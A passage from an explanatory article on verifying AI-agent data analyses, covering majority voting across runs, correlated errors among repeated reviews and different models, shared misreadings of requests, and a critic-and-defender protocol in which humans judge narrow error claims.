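| All three runs agree | 56 | 10 | 18% |
| At least two of three runs agree | 91 | 10 | 11% |

Voting removes the slips, but the ten misread questions remain however many runs the manager adds. Requiring unanimity makes matters slightly worse, because each extra run eliminates some correct answers, while the runs always agree on the misread questions.

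Real agents make both kinds of error. The five estimates of a galaxy's dark matter differed widely, while repeated runs of the eye analysis left out the same eyes. On the payment questions, the majority vote in Qiu and colleagues' study was wrong more often than right, even with 16 attempts.

Repeated reviews by the same model also tend to miss the same errors. In *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health Economic Model*, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each spreadsheet three times. The published totals imply that it found 51 of the 72 planted errors every time, seven twice, six once and eight never. If each review had independently had an 80% chance of finding each error, the model would on average have found about 37 errors every time and missed fewer than one every time. A majority vote across the three reviews found 81% of the errors, no better than a single review. Counting every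 error found at least once raised the rate to 89%.

Using different models should make shared errors rarer, but the models still make some of the same mistakes, as pooled reviewers do. In the study of river flows, five of the six models made the same error, so a vote among them would have confirmed it.

A misreading is the most persistent of these problems because it comes from the question, which every analyst receives. If a manager asks for "last quarter" and means the fiscal quarter, a second agent, a different model and a human programmer may all choose the calendar quarter, write flawless code and get identical totals. Their agreement shows that the calculation is reproducible, but not that it answers the question the manager meant. Disagreement doesn't prove an error either, since competent analysts can make different defensible choices.

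### Human rulings on one alleged error

When two analyses differ or a reviewer raises an objection, somebody has to decide who is right. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this even when nobody can judge the whole answer. A critic must point to one specific error and supply evidence that a person can check by looking at a small part of the work. For a long proof, the evidence could be a counterexample to one step, and the person would only have to decide whether the counterexample works.

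A critic can claim that the answer contains an error, that the question is ambiguous or contradictory, or that the answer omits something a reader needs to verify it. The critic and the defender may debate the claim for up to five turns each. A panel of other models then votes. If the panel is unanimous, its verdict stands. Otherwise, a person decides whether to uphold the claim, reject it or leave it unresolved.

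Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, which wrote 352 mathematics questions and answered one another's, giving 2,464 answers. Most answers never reached a person, so the human judging took about 90 hours, an average of a little over two minutes for each of the 2,464 answers. The human judges all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and could use AI tools.

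Judging a claim seems much easier than producing a correct answer. When the researchers replaced the human judges with models, including the old and weak GPT-3.5, the rankings were almost the same (a rank correlation of at least 0.98, where 1 is identical). Finding errors was also easier than avoiding them. Measured against a stronger model's verdicts, the eight models' critiques were right 88% to 96% of the time, while the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%.

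The method can show that an answer is wrong, when a person upholds a well-supported objection to it, but it can't show that an answer is right, because the critics may have missed an error. Marro and colleagues compared pairs of answers that had survived criticism and found that 4.2% of the pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Among pairs from the strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%. The low rate is reassuring if the models are usually right, but models that share a mistake would also agree.

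All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a counterexample settles a dispute. Some disputes in data analysis are just as clear. A manager can check claims like "Order 3 appears twice in the table you summed" or "the analysis includes only patients older than 50, but the plan says 50 or over" in a few seconds without reading any code. Other disputes, such as whether an analysis should adjust for differences between countries, can't be settled this way, and the statisticians who judged whole analyses of immigration and welfare agreed little more often than chance.

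Narrow questions can also help when everyone misreads a request in the same way. Comparing results cannot reveal that everyone used the wrong quarter, but a reviewer can point out that "last quarter" has two meanings and show that they give different totals. The person who made the request can then say which one they meant. The reviewer still has to think of the objection first, and an agent could help by listing every period, filter and definition it had to choose.

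The best results for the health economic models came from a similar division of labour. The purpose-built agent reviewed each model first, which took about two hours, and senior experts then judged its findings.
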